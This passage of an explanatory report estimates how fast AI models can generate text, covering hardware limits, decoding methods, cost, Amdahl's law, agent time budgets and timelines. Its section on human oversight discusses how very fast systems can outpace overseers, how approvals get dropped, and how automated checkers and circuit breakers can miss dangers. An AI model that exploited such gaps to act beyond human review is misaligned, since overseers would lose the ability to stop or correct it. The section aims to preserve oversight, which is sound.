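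For the same 405-billion-parameter model, Erdil's fuller version gives a maximum of only 122 tokens per second on H100 chips, even with software that drafts several tokens at once. The two studies differ mainly in the delay they assume for each exchange between chips. Erdil's fixed delays total 10.8 microseconds per exchange, based on Nvidia's own communication software, while LIMINAL's 1.5 microseconds is based on specialised chips with very fast links. Erdil's figure is therefore closer to what ordinary GPU clusters of that generation could do, and LIMINAL's is a target for hardware designers.

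### The communication floor

Suppose memory and arithmetic took no time at all. With four exchanges per layer, a 126-layer model would still need 504 exchanges per token, one after another. If each took a single hop of one microsecond, a token would take

$$126 \times 4 \times 1\ \mu\text{s} = 504\ \mu\text{s}$$

which limits the model to about 2,000 tokens per second, or 250 to 500 times the human pace of four to eight. This is the communication floor for a model spread over chips with one-microsecond links. It is a generous estimate, because even two chips in a ring need two hops to exchange and add up their results.

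The table replaces the one-microsecond hop with other delays. The 350-nanosecond figure is the chip-to-chip delay that Tom's Hardware reports for Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that keep all their data in SRAM.

| Time for each exchange | Time per token | Limit (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's fixed delays, 10.8 µs | 5.4 ms | 180 |
| Two hops, 2 µs | 1.0 ms | 990 |
| One hop, 1 µs | 0.50 ms | 2,000 |
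| One hop in Groq 3 LPX, 350 ns | 0.18 ms | 5,700 |
| Light crossing one metre, 3.3 ns | 1.7 µs | 595,000 |
| Sound crossing one metre of diamond, 58 µs | 29 ms | 34 |

The speed of light would allow exchanges 300 times faster than one-microsecond hops, so engineers have a lot of room to reduce the delay.

The figure for light leaves out the time the calculation takes. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. If there are 16,384 products, enough processors working together could add them in pairs over 14 rounds. If the multiplication and each round of addition take four clock cycles at 2 GHz, one matrix multiplication takes 30 nanoseconds and 504 take about 15 microseconds. Adding the 1.7 microseconds for light brings the total to about 17 microseconds per token. That is roughly 60,000 tokens per second, or 7,000 to 15,000 times the human pace.

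Reading 405 gigabytes of weights about 60,000 times per second would take a bandwidth of 24 petabytes (24,000 terabytes) per second. A Groq 3 LPX rack already has 40 petabytes per second, though the model would need four racks to fit. The estimate leaves out routing, the calculations for attention, and the problem of fitting and cooling the hardware within a metre.

A million times the human pace would be four to eight million tokens per second. At that rate, a dense 126-layer model that decodes one token at a time has a quarter to half a nanosecond for each matrix multiplication and the exchange after it. That is about one clock cycle, in which light travels 7 to 15 centimetres. Hardware anything like silicon therefore can't run such a model a million times faster than people talk. Reaching that speed would take much faster switches or an algorithm with far fewer serial steps.

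The figure for sound is misleadingly low because nobody would build a mechanical computer a metre wide. At the storage density Freitas estimates for rod logic, the model's weights would fit in a cube about 70 micrometres wide. Sound would cross the cube in four nanoseconds and make 504 crossings in two microseconds, only slightly longer than light would take to cross a metre 504 times. However, the processors would take up more room, and the slower gates would add more delay than the signals' travel time.

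### The fastest systems in late 2026

The highest measured speeds come from small models. *The path to ubiquitous AI* (Bajic) describes a Taalas chip with the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into its circuits. It produces about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, or one every 59 microseconds. The chip never has to fetch weights from a separate memory, and the whole model fits on it, so both main delays nearly disappear. At half a byte per weight, an ordinary chip would need 68 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth to match this speed, about 20 times what an H100 has.

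The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* confirms the speed and reports that the same model runs at about 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras's hardware and 600 on Groq's. Taalas stored each weight in only three or six bits, and Bajic acknowledges that this makes the model's answers somewhat worse. The model was also far from the best available when the chip came out.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured 3,431 tokens per second on Groq 3 LPX running Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model about four times as large. According to Tom's Hardware, the next-fastest public service reached 870 tokens per second, but it was shared among many customers, while the test system handled one request at a time. Nvidia reached 10,996 tokens per second on the same model in its own demonstration. MarketBeat reports that Nvidia is now shipping the first production racks.

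The rack has enough bandwidth to read Gemma's 31 gigabytes of weights 1.3 million times per second. The measured rate is almost 400 times lower, so memory bandwidth for the weights is not the limit on this machine.

The most capable models are slower. In *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) calculates that this is 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, which implies about 70 tokens per second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8. Cerebras can split a model by layers, so that each wafer passes its results to the next only once per token. Most data transfers then happen within a wafer, which is much faster than sending data between chips.

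OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with an ultrafast mode that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, says this mode runs at up to eight times the standard speed but gives no rate in tokens per second. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a median of 84 tokens per second on live traffic for the model's fast mode. If the standard mode is slower than that, as it presumably is, eight times its speed would be less than about 670 tokens per second.

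The table compares these rates with people talking (4.0 to 5.9 tokens per second) and reading silently (5.6 to 8.4).

| System and model | Tokens per second | Source of the figure | Times human talking | Times human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas, Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | Taalas's own tests | 2,900–4,250 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Groq 3 LPX, Gemma 4 31B | 10,996 | Nvidia's demonstration | 1,900–2,700 | 1,300–2,000 |
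| Groq 3 LPX, Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis | 580–860 | 410–610 |
| Cerebras, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | OpenAI's stated maximum | 130–190 | 90–130 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 | Median on live traffic | 14–21 | 10–15 |

The fastest frontier model with a published rate writes about 100 to 200 times faster than people talk, and a small model has exceeded 2,000 times the speed of speech. These ratios compare how fast text appears, not how fast a system thinks. Models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and if a model needs ten times as many tokens as a person would to reach the same conclusion, a 150-fold advantage shrinks to 15-fold. The human rates also leave out wordless thought. The comparison with human reading understates how fast models read, because they process a prompt in parallel.

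Several companies expect their systems to produce text faster soon. Tom's Hardware reports that Cerebras projects up to 10,000 tokens per second on small models in 2027, twice its projection for frontier models. The small-model speed would be roughly 1,200 to 2,500 times the human pace.

Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, on 30 Taalas chips. This is probably a projection too, since Bajic describes the 8-billion-parameter Llama as the company's first product and says it plans a frontier model for its next generation of chips.

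### Software that needs fewer serial steps

All of these limits depend on how many passes a model needs and how many exchanges each pass takes, and software can reduce both.

The most common method is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking can happen in parallel because the drafted tokens are already there, like the tokens of a prompt. It works as follows:

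1. The small model writes a draft of, for example, five tokens, one at a time.
2. The large model calculates, in one pass, how likely it would have been to choose each of them.
3. The software goes through the draft in order. It keeps every token that the large model considers at least as likely as the small model did, and keeps the others with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
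4. At the first rejected token, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement using the large model's probabilities, adjusted so that the final text has the same statistics as text from the large model alone.

If each token has a probability a of passing and the draft has g tokens, the average number of tokens per round is

$$\frac{1 - a^{g}}{1 - a}$$

With a = 0.8 and g = 5, a round produces 3.4 tokens on average. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds for the large model and 1 millisecond for the small one, a round takes 15 milliseconds, or about 4.5 milliseconds per token instead of 10. Longer drafts soon stop helping, because later tokens are less likely to be accepted and the small model still has to generate them one at a time. Even if drafting took no time, the speedup at this acceptance rate could not exceed a factor of five.

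Erdil found acceptance rates of 70% to 90% in tests with Llama models. Erdil estimates that a rate of 80% would make the 70-billion-parameter model 66% faster and the 405-billion-parameter model twice as fast, with no increase in cost per token. The gain is likely to be smallest when the text is hardest to predict, because more of the small model's predictions are then wrong.

Diffusion language models go further and drop the left-to-right order. In a typical design, the model starts with a block of blank positions, predicts all of them at once, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and repeats until the block is full. If it fills 256 positions in 32 passes, it needs an eighth as many passes as ordinary decoding. It does about 32 times as much arithmetic, but much of it can run on hardware units that would otherwise be idle.

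Tokens that a diffusion model fills in during the same pass can't depend on one another, so the text may contradict itself if the model uses too few passes. If Liu and colleagues are right that some problems need long chains of serial computation, a diffusion model would also need many passes on those problems and would lose much of its advantage.

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, also save reading time by dividing most of their weights into groups called experts and using only a few groups for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion per token, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. At two bytes per weight, reading only the parameters it uses raises the ceiling at an H100's bandwidth from 35 to 128 tokens per second.

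Sparsity helps most when a model serves one user at a time, because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses a quarter of the experts at random, a batch of eight tokens uses about 90% of them. Sparsity also doesn't reduce the number of layers. Even so, Erdil gives a maximum speed of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, and 122 for the dense Llama 405B.

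Developers can also reduce communication by changing the layers. Google's PaLM models ran attention and the feed-forward network in parallel instead of one after the other, which can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. In the 126-layer example, this would halve the minimum communication time to 252 microseconds and raise the limit to about 4,000 tokens per second.

### Why speed costs more

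Serving users in batches lets a chip read the weights once for the whole batch. An H100 using two bytes per weight could serve about 300 users per reading before the arithmetic took longer than the reading. In the simplest case, batching up to that size would not make any user wait longer.

With many chips, large batches do slow everyone down, because the amount of data in each exchange grows with the number of users. An operator who wants more speed has to serve fewer users at once, use more chips, or both. Erdil's figures for Llama 405B show how much this can cost at a rent of two dollars per chip per hour:

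| | Economical setup | Fastest setup |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 8 | 48 |
| Users at once | 58 | 1 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 61 | 122 |
| Cost per million tokens | $1.31 | about $220 |

Forty-eight chips cost 96 dollars per hour and, at 122 tokens per second, produce about 440,000 tokens in that time. Doubling the speed therefore makes each token almost 170 times as expensive. Most of that increase comes from very small gains in speed. Davies and colleagues found that reducing the speed for each user of a 70-billion-parameter model from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second let the system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

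Sharing a model among many users helps less when texts are long, because each user has a separate key-value cache. For Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, the cache for 100,000 tokens of earlier text is 36 gigabytes per user. According to Erdil, reading this cache on H100 chips costs about six dollars per million tokens generated, no matter how many people use the system.

Fast hardware is also expensive because each chip stores so little. A Groq 3 chip holds about 500 megabytes, so a 31-billion-parameter model needs around 62 of them at one byte per weight, while a single Nvidia Rubin chip could hold nine copies of the model. Davies and colleagues calculate that, when users don't need high speed, systems that keep everything in SRAM are nearly ten times less cost-effective than those with DRAM.

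Prices partly reflect speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price list charges 50 dollars per million output tokens at standard speed, 100 dollars in fast mode, and 25 dollars in batch mode, which is for work that can wait. At the fast price and Vercel's median of 84 tokens per second, an hour of continuous output costs about 30 dollars. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed.

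Taalas's chip is an exception to this pattern. Bajic estimates that it costs a twentieth as much to build as competing hardware and uses a tenth of the power, while running nearly ten times faster. The drawback, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), is that the chip can only run the model it was made with, apart from small adjustments, and leading developers replace their models every few months. Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. AMD agreed in August to buy the company.

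## How much sooner faster AI finishes its work

A system that thinks 100 times faster than a person rarely finishes a project in a hundredth of the time. Most projects also involve waiting for a test to run, a chemical reaction to finish or a colleague to reply, and faster thinking alone doesn't shorten those waits.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes eight days, and the project finishes in 28 days instead of 100, or 3.6 times sooner. If the thinking becomes a million times faster, it takes seven seconds, but the project still takes 20 days because the experiments are no faster.

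Engineers call the general formula Amdahl's law:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the share of the original time spent thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p). When p is 0.8, that limit is five. A thinker, however fast, could finish the 100-day project 1,000 times sooner only if the waiting took less than two and a half hours.

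The computer architect Gene Amdahl originally made this argument about machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed managed data and apparently had to run in sequence. Designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by a factor of three, so extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times faster.

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) objected that people with faster machines don't keep solving the same problem. His team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's law predicts speedups of 110 to 200 for the programs' serial share of 0.4 to 0.8%, but the team reported 1,016 to 1,021. They had made the problems bigger as they added processors, which increased the parallel work and left the serial work almost unchanged.

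By Gustafson's measure, a thinker a million times faster could speed up the 100-day project about 800,000 times, because it would do 219,000 years' worth of thinking in the 80 days. The project would still finish on the same date. The result might be much better, but it would come sooner only if some of the extra thinking replaced waiting.

### Thinking instead of testing

If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses this example and argues that waiting for experiments is less fixed than the hour in the shop. A good enough thinker might find the answer in existing data or think of a quicker test. It could also run many crude tests at once,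 combine several questions in one experiment, or build a device that works whichever answer is right.

If better planning divides the waiting time by k, the formula becomes

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1 - p)/k + p/s}$$

For the 100-day project, this gives:

| Waiting time | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit for any thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (20 days) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
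| Halved (10 days) | 5.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| A tenth (2 days) | 10 | 48 | 50 |
| A hundredth (4.8 hours) | 12 | 360 | 500 |

Faster thinking also makes more planning worthwhile. Suppose a project could skip half of its experiments with ten times as much thinking. A person would have to think for an extra 720 days to save ten days of waiting, while a system that thinks 1,000 times faster would need an extra 17 hours.

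How much the waiting can be shortened depends on the field. Einstein's general relativity matched Mercury's known orbit before astronomers tested it on new data during the 1919 eclipse, so careful thinkers had good reason to accept it without waiting for that test. *If Anyone Builds It* also cites the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years after improving its methods, but still finished only two years ahead of its 15-year schedule.

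Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that thinking can't always replace data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, so greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Amodei also expects some large projects to have a minimum duration, partly because experiments often build on one another. If four of the ten two-day experiments in the 100-day project have to run in sequence, the project takes at least eight days, even if the other six run at the same time.

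Other delays happen because nobody has had the right idea. According to Amodei, biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that with many more talented researchers, discoveries of this importance could come at least ten times as often. He expects waiting to limit AI heavily at first, but less as AI systems help to develop faster experimental methods.

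### Sensing and acting

A fast AI system also has to get information from the world and act on it. Sandberg points out that a sensor receiving energy at a rate I and taking f samples per second gets only I/f of energy per sample.

Suppose a camera pixel receives a million photons per second. At 1,000 frames per second, it collects about 1,000 photons per frame. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies by about √1,000, or 32, an error of 3%. At a million frames per second, the pixel collects one photon per frame on average, and the error is as large as the signal. To get back to 3%, the system has to add up 1,000 frames, which takes a millisecond, or use light 1,000 times as bright.

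Acting involves a different delay. A signal travelling at speed v takes 2L/v seconds to reach a part at distance L and return. A processor running at f cycles per second therefore waits

$$\text{cycles} = \frac{2Lf}{v}$$

Sandberg's paper gives this as 2L/vf, which must be a mistake, because that expression has units of seconds squared and implies that a faster processor would wait fewer cycles.

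The table applies the formula to a robot arm connected by a one-metre copper cable and to a server 10,000 kilometres away by optical fibre. It assumes that the arm takes a tenth of a second to move and that the server replies instantly.

| | Robot arm | Distant server |
|---|---|---|
| Signal there and back | 13 nanoseconds | 95 milliseconds |
| Movement or reply | 100 milliseconds | 0 |
| Total wait, in cycles at 2 GHz | 200 million | 190 million |
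| Tokens a model could write meanwhile, at 750 per second | 75 | 71 |
| Subjective wait for a million-fold mind | 28 hours | 26 hours |

Either wait is about as long as a present-day model takes to write a short paragraph, but would amount to more than a day for a mind sped up a million-fold.

The arm's delay comes almost entirely from its own movement, so a smaller arm would shorten it. Sandberg notes that many physical systems have response times proportional to their size. A one-millimetre arm might respond in a tenth of a millisecond, although it couldn't do the same jobs. The server's delay is harder to reduce, since even light in a vacuum would take 67 milliseconds for the round trip. A designer would have to send fewer messages or run a copy of the system near the server.

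### What different kinds of work wait for

The durations below are invented, except for the two months for one round of chip manufacture, which is how long Taalas says it needs to turn a new model into hardware. The last two columns assume that thinking becomes 1,000 times faster and nothing else changes.

| Work | Thinking | Waiting | New total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 100 days | 10 minutes of computer proof-checking | 2.6 hours | 935 |
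| Writing software with long tests | 30 days | 30 test runs of 8 hours | 10 days | 4.0 |
| Designing a chip | 200 days | Two rounds of manufacture, 60 days each | 120 days | 2.7 |
| Developing a chemical process | 70 days | Ten one-week reactions | 70 days | 2.0 |
| Training a new AI model | 30 days | One 60-day training run | 60 days | 1.5 |

Mathematics benefits most because nearly all the time it takes is spent thinking. But a mathematician who needs long numerical calculations is in much the same position as the programmer.

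Software tests are computation, so more hardware can shorten them. Each eight-hour test takes 15 minutes if the programmer divides it among 32 machines. The whole project then takes about eight hours instead of the original 40 days, which is 117 times faster. This wouldn't work if the test were one long simulation in which each step depends on the one before.

A training run is also computation, but it already uses as many chips as the developer can spare, so its length depends on the supply of computing power. That supply also affects the overall pace of AI research.

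Chemistry and manufacturing are less flexible. Amodei writes that chemical reactions and cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years. If the chemist can choose all ten reactions in advance, the reactions can run at the same time and finish in one week, which raises the speedup from two to 20. If each choice depends on the previous result, the reactions still take ten weeks. A chip designer with very good simulations could skip the second round of manufacturing and finish 5.3 times sooner, but the factory still has to build the chip layer by layer.

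Better estimates would need figures for how long particular technologies take to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes specifying how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, then estimating how long they would take to develop a particular technology. It says almost nobody is doing this.

### How AI agents spend their time now

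An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. It writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result before deciding what to do next. How much a faster model helps depends on how much of the agent's time is spent generating tokens rather than waiting for the tools.

The best evidence for everyday programming comes from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Between a developer's request and the agent's final answer, running tools took 59.8% of the total time and generating tokens took 41.0%. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because the two sometimes overlapped.) A model that generated tokens instantly would therefore cut the total time only by a factor of about 1.7.

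Most requests would gain far more than that. The median generation time was 28.8 seconds, while the median tool time was 0.3 seconds. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time.

Scientific work can involve even more waiting. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as estimating the distances of galaxies with specialised software. Running the tools took 54 to 73% of the time, depending on the model. The fastest model generated 127 tokens per second, compared with 70 for a larger model, but took only 18% more steps per minute.

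Other studies found that tools took a smaller share of the time: 13 to 48% in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) and 16 to 37% in *SPORK* (2026), which included web research. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), tools averaged 20 to 35% of coding agents' active time, but the share for individual tasks ranged from 0 to 86%. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) tested agents that operate ordinary desktop programs, and one of them, Agent S2, spent 76 to 96% of its time on model calls for planning and reflection.

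| Study | Share of time outside the model | Speedup if the model took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedmann and colleagues | 54–73% | 1.4–1.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 60% | 1.7 |
| *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* | 13–48% | 2.1–7.7 |
| *SPORK* | 16–37% | 2.7–6.3 |
| *AgentCgroup* | 20–35% | 2.9–5.0 |
| *OSWorld-Human*, Agent S2 | 4–24% | 4–25 |

These speedups are approximate. Most count all the time outside the tools as model time, although the software that runs the loop can take up to 9% of the total. *AgentCgroup* also found that starting the agent and its computing environment took 31 to 48% of the whole task. Including that time lowers the paper's speedup limit to about 1.7 or 1.8.

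Engineers can remove some of the waiting. When OpenAI introduced a model that produced nearly 1,000 tokens per second, compared with about 65 for earlier ones, the software that handled each request became the bottleneck (Yu and Nathan, 2026, *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*). The engineers kept a connection open and stored earlier work instead of repeating it, which made agents up to 40% faster overall. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports 80% less overhead per round trip. Cognition ran into a similar problem with a model ten times faster, and its *SWE-1.5* reports savings of up to two seconds per step.

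Suppose each step involves 214 tokens, the median that Zhu and colleagues found, and two seconds of overhead. At 65 tokens per second, the step takes 5.3 seconds. At 1,000 tokens per second, it takes 2.2 seconds, so a 15-fold increase in token speed makes the step only 2.4 times faster. Cutting the overhead by 80% as well brings the step down to 0.6 seconds, nearly nine times faster than at the start.

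People cause the longest waits. Zhu and colleagues found that 92.3% of session time passed between an agent's answer and the developer's next message. Much of this was idle time, since some developers left sessions open for days. Even after capping each gap at an hour, these gaps made up 64.3% of session time, so an agent that answered instantly would shorten the sessions by a factor of less than 1.6.

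### What speed gaps mean for human oversight

Some of that human time goes into checking the agent's work, which gets harder as systems speed up. At 750 tokens per second, a model writes in one hour what a person would need 90 to 130 hours to read. If an overseer takes five seconds to notice a problem and press a stop button, the model writes another 3,750 tokens in that time. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience those five seconds as about 58 days.

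Sandberg describes two gaps between fast systems and the people who oversee them. A cybernetic gap opens when a system changes faster than its controllers can observe it, decide what to do and respond. An ethical gap opens when a system acts faster than people can work out what it should do. A mind running a million times faster than a human one could do a subjective century of work towards a goal in 53 minutes, which is too little time for most institutions to reconsider the goal.

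Operators can make a fast AI system pause before any action for as long as they like, and a pause is most useful before an action that nobody can undo. But waiting takes up a larger share of the total time as the system speeds up. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps of five seconds each, and a person spends ten seconds approving each one. The job takes 25 minutes. Making the agent 100 times faster only cuts this to about 17 minutes, nearly all of it approval time. If the person approves just the five riskiest steps, the faster agent finishes the job in 55 seconds.

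Operators will therefore be tempted to drop most approvals. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals cause some of the longest delays around Codex's tool calls, and they recommend faster automatic approval. Automatic approval may be sensible for harmless commands, but it still requires a way to identify dangerous ones.

Stock exchanges face the same problem with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when the market meets a set condition. Sandberg warns that they stop only the events their designers described in advance, so they can create a false sense of security. Triggers cause false alarms if they are too broad and miss real dangers if they are too narrow.

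Another reply is that fast systems can check other fast systems. An automated checker can examine every step without falling behind, and people can take months to design and test it beforehand. This already happens on a small scale. Yu and Nathan sped up some of OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that flag problematic conversations, partly by making them process only new text instead of the whole conversation each time. But a checker also has to keep track of earlier messages to catch a harmful plan spread over many of them.

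Automated checking closes much of the cybernetic gap only if the checker is reliable, and people can't verify all of its decisions as it makes them. They can review a sample afterwards, which helps with repeated small errors but not with a single irreversible one. A checker also doesn't close the ethical gap, because people still have to decide what it should enforce.

Competition makes both remedies harder to keep. In high-frequency trading, a one-millisecond advantage may be worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to estimates Sandberg cites. A company that makes its AI system wait for human approval could lose business to one that doesn't. A rule that imposes the same delay on everyone removes that disadvantage, and Sandberg cites mandatory delays on stock markets as an example.

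## How soon much faster AI systems could appear

How long people have to prepare rules like these depends on when much faster AI systems arrive, which in turn depends on what people still have to design, manufacture or invent. The date can't be calculated from physical limits, because they are the same whether someone builds such a system next year or never.

### Four routes to more speed

The table sorts the routes by what each still needs. The dates for Jalapeño, OpenAI's own AI chip, come from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026).

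| Route | What is still missing | Lead time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing chips for speed instead of low cost | Customers who will pay for it | Days to months | In 2026, software changes more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some speeds in under two weeks |
| A new chip | Design, testing and mass production | 2 to 4 years | Work on Jalapeño began in mid-2024, and most of its output is due in late 2027 |
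| A new manufacturing process | A reliable process and a factory to run it | 2 to 3 years for the next silicon generation, 7 or more for new materials | Carbon nanotube layers went from a laboratory system in 2018 to a factory prototype in December 2025 |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Tools that can build the parts | Unknown | None |

Existing chips can run AI models faster than most users see. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) includes figures for Nvidia's GB300 chips running the model Kimi K2.5. At the most power-efficient setting, the chips handled 11,862 tokens per second per kilowatt. At the fastest setting, each user received 182 tokens per second, but the chips handled only 120 tokens per second per kilowatt, about a hundredth as many.

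A new chip takes years because the factory can't start making it until the design is complete, a point engineers call tape-out. Nvidia's Rubin chip reached tape-out in October 2025, and Shan and colleagues reported in August 2026 that systems using it were just starting to ship.

A new process may also need a new factory. *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027* (Chee, 2026) reports that Samsung expects to finish its fourth plant at Pyeongtaek in 2026 but to start mass production there in 2027 or later. A fifth won't open before 2028. These plants will make established kinds of memory, so a factory for a new kind of chip would probably take longer.

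Atomically precise manufacturing has no track record to extrapolate from. Drexler's thesis is 35 years old, and nobody has yet built one of the logic gates it describes.

### How much room is left

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement remain.

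| Source of improvement | Room left (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Better software | 13 |
| Better chips of the current kind | 2 |
| Better chips of any kind, up to about the Landauer limit | 6 |
| More chips, powered from sunlight that reaches the Earth | 5 |

The six orders of magnitude for chips include the two for current designs, so the total is 24.

For the software estimate, Davidson and colleagues assumed that the brain performs about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations during a lifetime of learning. They guessed that training GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, would take 10²⁹, so learning as efficiently as a person would save five orders of magnitude. They added 4 to 12 more because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. That gives a range of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13, most of which comes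 from their judgement about methods that nobody has found.

The chip estimates measure operations per joule, which might improve about 200-fold with current designs. At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough to erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If an operation on eight-bit numbers erases about ten bits, the maximum is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The note puts today's chips at 10¹³, a factor of three million lower. That is reasonably consistent with the Jalapeño chip, which does about 5 × 10¹² eight-bit operations per joule by Tom's Hardware's figures. Reversible computing could go beyond the Landauer limit.

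For production, Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 300,000, which they round down to five orders of magnitude.

### Why these gains are not gains in thinking speed

All these estimates measure effective computing power, which is the amount of computing hardware multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. This measure is closer to throughput than to serial speed.

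If chips used a millionth of the energy but their gates and wires were no faster, a data centre with enough chips could run a million times as many copies of a model on the same power, but each copy would generate text at the same speed as before. Making a million times as many chips would have the same effect. Lower energy use helps speed indirectly, because engineers can pack cooler circuits more closely.

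Better software can make a model faster if developers use the gain to shrink it. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, and developers often scale the two together. If an equally capable model needs a millionth of the training computation, it might therefore have a thousandth of the parameters. By Erdil's rule that the time per token grows with the square root of a model's size, it would write

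$$\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 32$$

times faster. In general, speed would grow only as the fourth root of the efficiency gain. Even all 13 orders of magnitude would make the model about 1,800 times faster, and would shrink a 405-billion-parameter model to about 130,000 parameters, far too few to hold what it knows. The calculation leaves out one other way to gain speed, which is to reach the same answer in fewer tokens.

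### The case for rapid progress

Some researchers expect AI systems to shorten these lead times by doing the research themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that software could improve especially quickly because a developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

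Whether progress would then accelerate depends on the returns to research, r. If doubling the total research effort so far doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1. If it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each improvement adds enough automated research to make the next one come sooner. When r is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research effort.

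Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half after full automation.

They also think this acceleration could bring atom-by-atom manufacturing forward by years or decades. But they acknowledge that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments and new supply chains take time, and by Amdahl's law the whole project can't take less time than those steps do.

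### Whether limited computing power would hold research back

The main objection to a software-driven acceleration is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold but the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers may be left waiting for experiments.

Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with a formula:

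$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The weight α measures how much computing power matters compared with labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, adding labour alone cannot raise the pace above α^(1/ρ).

Epoch AI, a research organisation, had pointed to American factories, where ρ is about −0.4, to argue that an acceleration would soon fizzle out. With equal weights, that value caps progress at about six times today's pace. Tom Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), arguing that ρ in AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, for these reasons:

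- Factory studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changes about twofold, not a thousandfold or more.
- They count extra workers, but not workers who are smarter or think faster.
- More efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips.
- Researchers can switch to methods that need fewer large experiments.

Davidson's calculations assume equal weights for computing power and labour. Other weights change the result enormously:

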